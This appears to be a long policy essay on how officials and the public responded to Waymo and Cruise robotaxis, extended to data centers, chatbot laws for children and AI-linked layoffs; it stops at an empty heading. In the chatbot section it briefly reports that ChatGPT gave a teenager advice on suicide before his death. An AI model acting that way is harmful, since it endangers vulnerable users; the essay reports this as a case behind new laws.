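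On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

On November 11, the DMV added the restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). The public learned of it six days later. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people and equipment were at work. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman stressed that the November cases came after earlier restrictions and corrections. The DMV seems to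 have been more concerned that the error returned after Waymo had said it was fixed than by the error itself.

Waymo replied that the entries on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and the Associated Press reports that the company was restricting freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt that followed the California DMV's order therefore extended to Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18, the DMV had given no date for a decision (Potter, *Waymo Is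 Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Someone who judges the cars by their crash rate could call the DMV's order a mistake. Riders who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway must now choose between a human driver and a longer trip on city streets, where there are more crashes per mile. If the cars are also safer than people on freeways, the order may cause a few injuries. But Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes excludes freeways, so the DMV had no published freeway comparison to weigh against what its officials had seen.

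The lack of collisions is also weak reassurance. Waymo's filing and the November cases add up to 16 entries, apparently with no crash in any of them. If each entry had a probability p of ending in a crash, the chance of no crashes in 16 entries would be (1 − p)^16, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.17. So the record is compatible with a crash in as many as one entry in six, and at that rate a fleet that kept entering work zones would soon hit something. About 900 Americans die in work-zone crashes each year, mostly with people driving. The true risk per entry is probably well below one in six, since the cars can see workers and brake, but the DMV could not have learned that from 16 cases.

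### Why officials react so strongly

Errors like these leave better evidence than most bad driving. The Austin school bus had cameras on its stop arms, and the Highway Patrol encounter had spread across social media before the DMV announced its order. People are also more likely to recognize and remember a Waymo than an ordinary sedan that does the same thing. Observers therefore notice a larger share of robotaxis' errors than of human drivers' errors. The recorded errors are real, but anyone who counts clips will overestimate how often robotaxis make errors compared with human drivers.

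The people affected by these errors also tend to be public employees. Firefighters, police officers, school bus drivers and highway crews meet the cars at work, write reports about them, and have superiors who can call a state agency. People a robotaxi films on the sidewalk have no such connections. Police departments benefit from Waymo's video, but they still have plenty of reason to complain about a car that ignores a patrol car.

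A driverless car has no driver to take instructions or blame. A police officer can wave a human driver back from a closed lane, shout at one who blocks an ambulance, or write a ticket that makes the driver more careful. The officer on Interstate 280 had to put a patrol car in front of the Waymo. In Austin, someone more than a thousand miles away answered the question about the bus incorrectly. California's new citations let the police record a violation, but the person who receives the notice was never in the car.

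Small errors by driverless cars become a regulatory problem mainly because the fleet shares software. When seven Waymos drive into a work zone on one day, the state learns something about all 3,871, whereas one person's mistake reveals almost nothing about other drivers. The state's usual penalties also don't fit, because it can take away one bad driver's license without affecting the other 27 million Californians with licenses, but any action on Waymo's permit affects every car. Restricting the permit to certain roads, as the DMV did, is the mildest such action, and far milder than what it did to Cruise.

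Shared software also lets a company correct an error across its fleet. In June, Waymo updated every affected car within about two weeks, which can't be done with the human drivers who pass school buses. This advantage depends on the update working. A company that repeats an error after announcing a fix has lost its best defense, so regulators have good reason to care more about a repeat than about a first offense.

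### Whether these cases are about performance

Whether these cases show that things other than performance decide how robotaxis are treated depends on what performance means. Nearly all of them support that view if it means the crash rate, since California restricted Waymo, which had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over errors that caused none. Most of them count against it if performance means driving well. If Waymo's cars had stayed out of the construction zones, the DMV would have had no reason to act, though jobs, cameras and politics would have been just as much of an issue.

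The American cases compare as follows.

| Case | Crash | What would have satisfied officials | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire scenes, San Francisco, 2023 | One, with a fire truck | Cars that keep clear and obey crews | Halved Cruise's fleet after the crash, later set the two-minute rule |
| Cruise, October 2023 | One, with severe injuries | A car that stayed still, and a full account | Suspended its permits for driverless cars |
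| Power cut, December 2025 | None at issue | Cars that don't all wait for help at once | Inquiries, no loss of permits |
| School buses, from September 2025 | None | Cars that stop and stay stopped | Recall, then an inquiry into the recall |
| Construction zones, 2026 | None reported | Cars that recognize closures | Barred driverless Waymos from California freeways |

Better driving would have prevented the complaint in every row, though it would not have corrected Cruise's false report. These are conduct objections, which engineers can address, and they shouldn't count as evidence that the public or its officials will reject a car that drives perfectly.

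Crash rates can account for some of these cases too. Passing a school bus and driving among road workers are dangerous because they will sooner or later end in a collision, which a crash rate measured over enough miles would include. An official who acts on the near misses is trying to keep the rate low before the statistics exist. On this reading, the school bus inquiry and the freeway restriction serve Kelsey Piper's goal by a faster method. Blocked fire engines and dark intersections don't fit this reading. The person harmed when an ambulance arrives late is in a bedroom or a burning building, and the crash rate will never include that harm, however many miles it covers.

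Honesty is harder to classify. It looks like part of performance, since a company whose cars drove perfectly would have had nothing to hide on October 3, 2023, but regulators also need it to judge performance. Officials almost never watch the cars drive, so they rely on the company's filings, videos and recall notices. If these are misleading, officials can't tell a good car from a bad one. Cruise's 65% figure may have been accurate, but the DMV had little reason to rely on it after finding that the company had left out the dragging. Regulators can't use crash rates without honest reporting, so punishing dishonesty doesn't put something else ahead of safety.

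The record is biased toward complaints about conduct, because agencies can act only on grounds the law gives them. The DMV may restrict a permit over unsafe driving or false statements, but not because taxi drivers will lose income. Its orders would therefore mention construction zones even if some of the officials, or the people pressing them, cared more about jobs. Elected bodies can give economic reasons more freely, and jobs were prominent among the reasons given in New York, Boston and Washington. Complaints about conduct can also help people with other grievances. San Diego's council asked for local control amid reports of robotaxis hindering emergency crews, and the city's taxi committee, which worries about drivers' livelihoods, had already protested about blocked streets.

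Cruise and Waymo both lost permissions they already had after objections to how their cars drove and, in Cruise's case, to the company's honesty. New York and Washington had not yet given any company permission, and they withheld it without anyone having to show that a car had driven badly.

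## Whether public fear predicts the rules

Officials kept driverless taxis out of New York and Washington, in line with national opinion. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 51% of American adults opposed the taxis in their own city or town, and 31% supported them. But there is little evidence that the level of public fear decides what officials do. There is fair evidence that a good ride makes people less afraid, though the usual comparison of riders with non-riders exaggerates the effect. More rides may therefore reduce fear without loosening the rules.

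### How uneasy people are

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71% would be uncomfortable, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

People can be afraid to ride in a driverless car without wanting to forbid others to. YouGov asked about people's own towns, which is close to what a council decides, and got a milder result than Pew did when it asked about comfort. In YouGov's poll, 30% strongly opposed driverless taxis, 21% somewhat opposed them and 18% weren't sure.

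*How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, a 2026 YouGov study, found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. When YouGov asked about taxis, 74% of Americans and 79% of Britons had little or no trust in driverless ones, and 78% of Americans and 85% of Britons would choose a human driver at the same price (YouGov).

Americans' belief in the safety of driverless cars fell while Waymo was building up its crash record. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that when Gallup asked the same question in 2018 and October 2025, the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars dropped from 28% to 19%. Over the same period, the share who expected the cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, while the share willing to own or lease one stayed at 19%.

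Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* found that 71% of respondents in 2021 said regular public reports of accidents caused by driverless cars would make the cars more acceptable. Federal rules already required companies to report crashes by then, and Waymo has since published comparisons with human drivers. Yet when YouGov polled people in May 2026, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. Either the reports haven't reached most people or they persuade fewer than expected.

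Opinion has warmed recently, though. YouGov put nearly the same questions to Americans three times:

| | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Support the taxis in their own town | not available | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them there | not available | 58% | 51% |
| Expect the cars to increase deaths and injuries | not available | 42% | 34% |
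| Expect the cars to reduce them | not available | 16% | 21% |

The March figure comes from YouGov's first round, and the next column comes from its September poll. A seven-point change between samples of about 1,100 would rarely occur by chance. One winter and spring are too short a period to distinguish a trend from the effect of temporary good news. The freeway restriction came six months after the last of these polls.

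### Why riders and non-riders differ

Pew found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of those who hadn't. The TBD National Center's survey of 8,567 adults found a similar gap. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 72% of riders and 21% of others would feel comfortable riding alone. People who already like the idea are the most likely to order a driverless car, so these gaps may overstate the effect of experience.

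Self-selection could explain the whole gap in Pew's data if people who were already very comfortable with the cars were about nine times as likely to try them. Riders who feel very comfortable make up about 2% of adults (40% of 5%), and non-riders who feel very comfortable make up about 4.7% (5% of 93%). So roughly 30% of very comfortable people have ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Other differences in ridership are also large. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, against 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college, and 10.2% for men and 4.1% for women. The groups most likely to ride are mostly the ones that were keenest on the cars before anyone could hail one.

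It is also unclear what some of these people rode in. Four percent of YouGov's respondents said they had been in a driverless car, 5% of Pew's, 7% of the TBD National Center's and 10% of Gallup's. Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, but Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, or about 21 million a year at that pace, many of them to the same customers. Gallup's riders must therefore include many people who rode in something else, perhaps a Tesla with its driver assistance switched on. Comparing riders with non-riders may partly mean comparing Tesla passengers with everyone else.

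Comparing whole cities avoids the problem of who chooses to ride. A survey of more than 3,000 consumers found that 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride, against 12% elsewhere. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, calls the difference in support for legalization a case of seeing is believing. But Waymo has favored cities with permissive laws, mild weather and plenty of people who already pay for rides, so residents may have been friendlier to robotaxis from the start. San Francisco's 23-point rise in support between 2023 and 2025 is better evidence of change because it follows one city over time, though the polls came from a group that favors the cars.

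Passing driverless cars every day has evidently not convinced most Los Angeles residents that they are safe. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey asked 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County about how they get around. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Ordinary ride-hailing got 12%, a difference that chance could explain, while the bus got 19% and private cars 27%. Yet Waymo's own figures show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same city.

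### What a single ride changes

Several studies have measured the same people's trust before and after a ride, which avoids comparing people who choose to ride with people who don't. Most found that trust rose.

*An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to an ordinary robotaxi trip. Thirty people who had never been in a self-driving car took a 40-minute trip through Guangzhou in a commercial Pony.ai taxi with nobody at the wheel. Their average trust rose by 0.74 on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Men's willingness to use the service rose by 0.69 points, but women's did not. The participants were 18 to 36 years old, two experimenters rode with each of them, and every trip went smoothly, so a nervous 60-year-old riding alone at night might react differently.

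In *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave 166 people short rides on a 200-meter route. The number who agreed that the technology was safe rose from 72 to 131, while the number who disagreed fell from 13 to 7. Most of the change came from people who had been neutral. The riders were attending a Florida conference on automated vehicles, so few began as opponents. Studies of cars that still need a driver found similar results. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), the average trust of 31 drivers rose from 4.84 to 6.12 after they first used an automated car in real traffic. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found better attitudes among 27 people after a ride in a partly automated car.

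None of these studies had a control group that answered the same questions twice without riding. People who have just accepted a free ride from researchers may give more favorable answers, and nobody followed them for months to see whether the effect lasted. The largest study, by the engineers' association SAE International, surveyed 1,395 people before and after demonstration rides between 2017 and 2019. According to WardsAuto, participants also used interactive displays and talked to experts, so any change in their answers can't be attributed to the ride alone. A better experiment would give free rides to a random half of the people who signed up, then question both halves a few months later.

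A bad ride can instead worsen people's attitudes. Long, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Before and after riding*, questioned 161 people before and after they rode a driverless shuttle on open roads in Dunedin, Florida, and recorded how often it braked abruptly. Abrupt braking worried participants most when they imagined themselves as drivers sharing the road with the shuttle. Their views about meeting it as drivers or pedestrians also worsened more than their views about riding in it. That should concern companies, because most people will meet the cars from outside.

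Riding in a car that drives well probably reduces fear by a moderate amount, for at least a short time. The national effect is small because only 7% of adults have ridden. Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap that Batur and Pendyala found, it would raise national comfort by less than four points. In YouGov's polls, the share of people who had ridden grew by only one point between September and May, so most of the seven-point rise in support must have happened among people who hadn't. More of them did know the taxis were nearby, and the share of people who said their town had driverless taxis rose from 12% to 19%.

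Less fear also doesn't mean less desire for rules. Three quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both. People also don't have to think well of a company to use it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while more of them considered using it.

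### Spread of service despite fear

In November 2021, when few cities had driverless taxis, about four in ten of Pew's respondents favored using driverless technology in taxis and a third opposed it. By May 2026, Waymo operated in more than ten American cities, and half of YouGov's respondents opposed having driverless taxis in their own town. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because people may accept the taxis in general but not where they live. But if public unease controlled the rules, Waymo's service should not have spread as it did.

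Regional opposition also doesn't consistently match the rules. The Northeast is the most opposed, with 61% against the taxis, and New York and Boston don't have them. The West is the least opposed and has the most service. But the South is about as opposed as the country as a whole, with 53% against and 30% in favor, and it includes Texas, Georgia and Florida, where companies have faced some of the fewest obstacles. Opposition in the West may also be lower partly because of the service there, rather than the other way around.

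Britain is a sharper test because its public was the most uneasy of the eight that YouGov studied. In a January 2026 poll of 5,168 British adults by YouGov (2026), 62% appear to have said that Britain should not allow fully driverless cars on its roads. Public fear had not stopped Parliament from passing a law in 2024 to permit them, and the government then brought forward small commercial pilots to 2026. *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (Visavadia, 2026) reported in February that Waymo hoped to carry passengers in London by September. The service is still only planned, so it isn't yet known how Londoners will treat the cars.

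### Thirteen decisions compared

The table below compares the main decisions about where the cars may run and on what terms. A "no" in the fourth column means that officials did not rely on a crash rate, although a company may have quoted one.

| Place and date | Body and its power | Main reason given | Crash rate a ground? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2015 | Governor, over state agencies | Economic growth | No, there was almost no record | Cars allowed |
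| San Francisco, 2023 | Supervisors, over land use only | Possible automated deliveries | No | Waymo garage refused, service unaffected |
| California, August 2023 | CPUC, over paid rides | Cars could make roads safer | Considered, but the data were too thin | Paid rides allowed |
| California, August 2023 | DMV, over driving permits | Crash with a fire truck | No, a single crash | Cruise fleet halved |
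| California, October 2023 | DMV, over driving permits | Unsafe cars and misleading account | No | Cruise suspended |
| Wuhan, 2024 | City officials, over the service | None reported | None reported | Service continued |
| Boston, 2025 | Council, over a proposed ordinance | Jobs | No | Undecided that November |
| New York State, February 2026 | Governor and legislature, who had to change the law | Jobs, from opponents | No | Plan withdrawn |
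| California, August 2026 | CPUC staff, over the passenger safety plan | Plan covered every required point | No | Waymo's area expanded |
| San Diego, September 2026 | Council, with no power over the cars | Local control | No | Request sent to the state |
| Minneapolis, October 2026 | Council, with disputed power, subject to a veto | Jobs and time to study | No | Vetoed |
| Washington, DC, November 2026 | Council committee, which had to approve a new law | Jobs and safety | No | Bill died on a tie |
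| California, November 2026 | DMV, over driving permits | Repeated entry into work zones | No | Waymo barred from freeways |

Officials did not base any of the thirteen decisions on a measured crash rate. The CPUC came closest in August 2023, though it lacked the data for a comparison. Comparing the decisions can't establish that crash rates mattered little, because nearly every decision since 2024 has concerned Waymo, whose cars run the same software in every city and have a similar record in most of them. That record can't explain why Phoenix has the cars and Boston doesn't, but a good record may still be a condition for having them anywhere. If Waymo's cars injured people three times as often as human drivers, the governors and mayors who defended the company would have had a much harder time doing so.

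Officials' responses to serious crashes support this. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests after one death, which also strengthened the senators who were holding up the federal bill. California halved Cruise's fleet a day after one collision. Companies lose permission quickly after a bad crash, but a good crash rate has not been enough on its own to win permission anywhere in the table. This evidence comes from only a few crashes, and in each case officials reacted to the event before they had a crash rate.

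### General fear

Public fear alone does not determine whether regulators allow driverless cars. Most Americans oppose the cars, but Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta have them. Fear also doesn't explain when regulators acted. The DMV barred Waymo from the freeways in a year when opinion was improving, and California first allowed paid rides in San Francisco when opponents there still outnumbered supporters.

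Fear might still affect the rules indirectly. In YouGov's May poll, only 8% strongly supported driverless taxis in their own town, while 30% strongly opposed them. A council member who votes against the cars before they arrive disappoints few voters, so an organized group can win that vote with little effort. After several years of service, the same vote would upset regular riders. Use could plausibly change the rules this way even if most people stay nervous, because only a minority would need to miss the cars. No city has yet voted on removing an established service, so this remains a guess.

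### Organized opposition

Drivers, unions or their allies opposed the cars in at least seven of the thirteen decisions: the San Francisco garage, Wuhan, Boston, New York, California's latest expansion, Minneapolis and Washington. They kept the service out in only two, New York and Washington. Wuhan's drivers had a stronger grievance than most and got nothing. Organized opposition alone is therefore a poor predictor of the result.

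Organized opposition is much better at predicting where elected officials try to restrict the cars. Taxi or labor groups took part each time a legislature or council in the table refused the cars, tried to restrict them or asked for the power to do so. Unease was widespread in Texas and Florida too, but unions there are weak and no comparable fight took place. Public unease seems to lead to a bill only when an organization takes it up.

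### Veto points

Opponents of driverless cars failed in Minneapolis with a council majority but succeeded in Washington with a tie. The best explanation is that they had to pass a measure in Minneapolis and only had to block one in Washington. New York's opponents didn't need a vote.

However, Arizona and Texas put the decision about driverless cars with the state partly because companies wanted it there, and companies then opened first where nobody could refuse them. Some of the apparent effect of veto points is therefore an effect of earlier lobbying. Veto points also don't explain why a body uses its power. The California DMV could have restricted Waymo at any time since it first issued the permits, but for years it let the fleet grow.

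### Visible errors

Driving errors explain the DMV's behavior well. Each of its three actions followed an event that officials could cite, and none followed a change in public opinion. Errors also gave San Diego's council an argument for local control. But they had nothing to do with keeping the cars out of New York, because no company was carrying passengers there. They also didn't stop the CPUC from approving paid rides in August 2023, despite the San Francisco fire department's complaints. The governor appoints the CPUC's commissioners, who don't answer to San Francisco voters or firefighters.

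The best explanation combines three of those above. Elected bodies restrict the cars when organized opponents press for it and the law allows it, and licensing agencies do so when errors recur or a company misleads them. General unease adds little beyond making refusal less politically risky. This explanation fits most of the table, but it doesn't account for the CPUC's 2023 approval, and Wuhan has to be treated as a special case.

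A rule fitted to thirteen known results is easy to find and may fail on the next one. This rule predicts that New York and Washington will stay closed until unions accept terms or lose an election, even if polls improve. It also predicts that Texas and Georgia will stay open even if polls worsen, unless the cars cause a run of serious incidents. If a state with weak unions and no notable incidents closed its roads to driverless cars after a drop in the polls, fear would deserve more weight than it gets here.

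### Dirt, personal safety and cameras

Neither cleanliness nor surveillance appears in the table. Personal safety appears once, in the CPUC's August 2026 approval, as something a company must plan for rather than a ground for refusal. California's ban on minors riding alone belongs to the same category. The permits address surveillance only through the DMV's requirement that companies tell passengers what data they collect.

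People's choices from YouGov's list of disadvantages of driverless taxis match this fairly well. They could choose as many as they liked, and technical malfunctions and lost jobs came first, at 59% each, followed by difficulty with unexpected situations (53%) and the lack of human help (49%). Confusion about liability got 40%, and disputes over injured people's right to sue helped stall the federal bill in 2018. Only 15% chose less privacy, while 26% counted more privacy as an advantage. So people worry about subjects similar to those officials act on, even though how much they worry does little to predict what officials decide. However, YouGov asked about riding, so people who dislike being filmed on the sidewalk had no obvious answer, and dirt wasn't on the list.

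The Los Angeles survey gives a reason for the silence on personal safety. Driverless taxis ranked second only to private cars for safety from harassment or crime. Among women, 21% considered them safe in this respect, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft, while men saw little difference (25% and 23%). Most of these women had never taken a driverless taxi, so their answers reflect expectations. They are still the best evidence so far that many women think the missing driver removes a danger. However, most women in Kothari's article were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers (56% even in Waymo's areas, and 69% elsewhere). The two findings are compatible, because a woman can think a robotaxi protects her from a predatory driver and still fear that it will crash.

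### Stated reasons and quiet cities

Officials don't always give their real reasons. A council member can call a rule about jobs a rule about safety because safety sounds less self-interested. The Minneapolis ordinance required a safety monitor, and its leading sponsor talked about automation displacing workers. Mayor Frey objected that the city might provoke the state to overrule it, but he may simply have wanted the cars. When Governor Hochul withdrew New York's plan, she avoided a vote that would have put legislators' reasons on record. The third column of the table is therefore the least reliable. The columns on legal power and outcome are much more reliable, which is one reason to trust the explanation based on veto points more than the others.

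The table also overstates how often people fight over the cars, because reporters cover tied votes and not cities where the service opens and nobody objects. Waymo runs in about fifteen American cities, and most of their councils never voted on whether to admit it, because the state had already decided. The chance of refusal is near one in two if only the disputes are counted, but it would be much lower across every city where Waymo has tried to operate. That lower figure would also be biased, since Waymo doesn't apply where it expects to lose.

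## Which objections are likely to govern advanced AI

Most of the councils in Waymo's cities never had the power to refuse its cars, but nearly every American town can refuse a building. In November 2026, voters in about forty places used that power against data centers, where companies train and run AI models. They worried about electricity bills, water and air, and would have had the same worries even if the models worked perfectly.

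These votes are a chance to test what robotaxis suggest about AI in general. The thirteen decisions compared above fit a simple hypothesis. An objection governs a technology, in the sense of deciding whether companies may use it or on what terms, when it meets three conditions:

- It attaches to something people can see in a particular place.
- An organized group takes it up.
- It reaches a body with the power to refuse.

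An objection that lacks these advantages may do well in polls and still change few rules.

The robotaxi cases are fair evidence about organization and the power to refuse, because both varied from place to place. They can't show whether visibility matters, since every robotaxi is visible on a public street. Objections to AI vary much more in how visible their targets are.

| Objection | What people can point to | Who organizes | Who can refuse | Result by December 2026 |
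|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers' effect on bills, water and air | A building | Local groups | Voters, councils, governors | Bans and pauses |
| Chatbots harming children | Named children | Parents, child-safety groups | Legislatures and courts, after launch | Conditions on the product |
| Lost jobs | Layoffs, often with several causes | Unions | Nobody, for most layoffs | Notice and human review |
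| Surveillance at work | A workplace | Unions | Legislatures | Narrow limits |
| Dangerous capabilities | Very little so far | Researchers, some developers | Developers, national governments | Limited release, reporting duties |

### Data centers

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3. The industry won one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other communities banned all data centers. A data center drawing 25 megawatts around the clock uses about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. Some of the votes in Illinois and one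 in New Jersey were only advisory.

The reasons voters gave were mostly about living near the data centers. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the grid. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida says people raised utility bills and data centers almost every time. These objections, like a taxi driver's fear for her income, are not about how well the technology performs.

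All three conditions held. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter changes in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Voters could refuse directly. MultiState counts twenty-three states that let citizens put measures on the ballot, and Mahoney reports that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

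Campaigners choose towns where they expect to win, so 40 wins out of 41 exaggerates how many places would refuse a data center. Those towns were probably close to typical, though. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers, close to the 77% of voters who rejected them at the ballot, according to Mahoney's figures. Opponents were also winning before November. Voters had decided four such measures by August 11, according to Ballotpedia (2026), and chose tighter limits each time.

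Election spending didn't help the AI industry much. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the midterms, and an affiliate focused on Ohio. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom his opponent had called "the face of data centers," lost his seat. Ruddock, who sympathizes with opponents of data centers, still warns that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Georgia is a clearer case because the office was closely connected to the complaint. After two years of anger over electricity bills, Democrats there won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996.

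Some governors have used their own powers to impose or block pauses on new data centers. On July 14, Kathy Hochul of New York, who had withdrawn her robotaxi plan five months earlier, ordered the first statewide pause. It covers projects above 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026), and it lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature had approved a pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState links that veto to the recent turn toward ballot measures. People who fail to block a project in one place try another, much as San Diego's council took its complaint about Waymo to the state.

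Some opposition to data centers may really be about AI. Kelsey Piper thought people attacked Waymos because they couldn't reach ChatGPT, and a data center is even easier to reach than a car. The 25-megawatt thresholds suggest that many voters were concerned about electricity, as they said, since a smaller data center can run a chatbot too. The motive for an outright ban, as in Granville, is harder to determine. New York's plan to make developers contribute to grid upgrades offers a rough test of whether electricity bills mattered or something else did, because concern about bills should ease where developers pay.

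For now, the votes govern where companies build and what they have to pay, but not the models themselves. A ban in Granville moves a data center to another town, and people in Granville can still use the models that run there. Local refusals could slow AI development only if there were enough of them to cause a shortage of sites, or if large states followed New York.

### Chatbots and children

States have regulated chatbots even though a chatbot has no address for neighbors to picket, which counts against the hypothesis. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by September 1, 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold long, personal conversations with their users. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten add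 protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content. Connecticut's is the strictest, because it forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably engage in any of a list of harmful interactions.

In these cases people could point to a child who had been harmed. California's legislators named their September law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had given him advice on it. The law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). On October 28, New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. Courts may shut down a chatbot that breaks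 the rules (ABC News (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Eight states also sued OpenAI in October.

The visibility condition must therefore change to require that an objection attach to something people can point to, which may be a place or a person. Elaine Herzberg is an example from the robotaxi record. Her death in Arizona influenced the governor and the Senate more than any crash rate could have.

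Legislators had no rate to look at anyway, because nobody publishes how often chatbots harm children per million conversations, or how that compares with the harm children come to from friends, strangers online or having nobody to talk to. With so many users, even a tiny rate produces victims. If one user in a million had a dangerous conversation each week, a service with a billion users would have a thousand such conversations a week. Each family's case would be real, but even together the cases would be almost no help in judging whether chatbots do children more harm than good.

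Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favors light regulation. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills and warns of a moral panic and a patchwork of laws that would burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms, but most of the laws that passed are close to this. They let children keep using chatbots and require companies to add safeguards, as California's CPUC did when it let Waymo carry passengers on condition that it filed a safety plan. California's chatbot law goes further than the CPUC did, since an independent auditor will check whether companies comply.

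The companies helped bring about this mild result. OpenAI supported the California law. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies have worked on such bills while seeking exemptions for some of their main products. Waymo, by contrast, fought the Minneapolis monitor rule because it would have ended Waymo's business there. A company that can meet a rule cheaply has less reason to fight it, and may gain if smaller rivals can't.

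### Jobs

Office workers may never know whether they were laid off because of AI, a bad quarter or both, whereas taxi drivers can see the car that might replace them. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts by the end of November, up from 54,694 a year earlier. That was 21% of all the cuts counted by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts they attribute to AI are around 1% of the total. However, employers choose which reason to give, so some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not disclose that AI played a part.

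Unions are pressing for laws on how employers use AI. On September 30, Governor Newsom signed two bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions and opposed by the state's Chamber of Commerce. Employers may no longer rely solely on software to discipline or fire a worker, and if they rely mainly on it, a person must check the decision against other information. Employers must also say in layoff notices when AI or automation was wholly or substantially the cause (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). Newsom had vetoed the Teamsters' bills to keep a driver in every heavy truck. Cost probably explains much of why he signed some bills and vetoed others. Reviewing a dismissal takes a manager about an hour, whereas the safety monitor proposed in Minneapolis would have cost more than $10 per trip.

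No public body can forbid most layoffs, so the hypothesis predicts that fear of losing work will bring workers warnings and money but won't stop the automation. Giella counts three states that now require disclosure. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The Atlanta drivers' proposed fee on robotaxi rides is also meant to help people through a change they can't stop.

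Licensed professions are in a stronger position than office staff. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that California also barred lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. That is closer to a rule requiring a human driver than anything the unions won for office staff. Lawyers need a license, and the state can discipline them, so a rule that a person must do the work is easy to write and enforce. Most clerks and programmers have no license to which a state could attach such a rule. Clients may pay more as a result, if AI could have drafted the brief as well for less.

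### Surveillance

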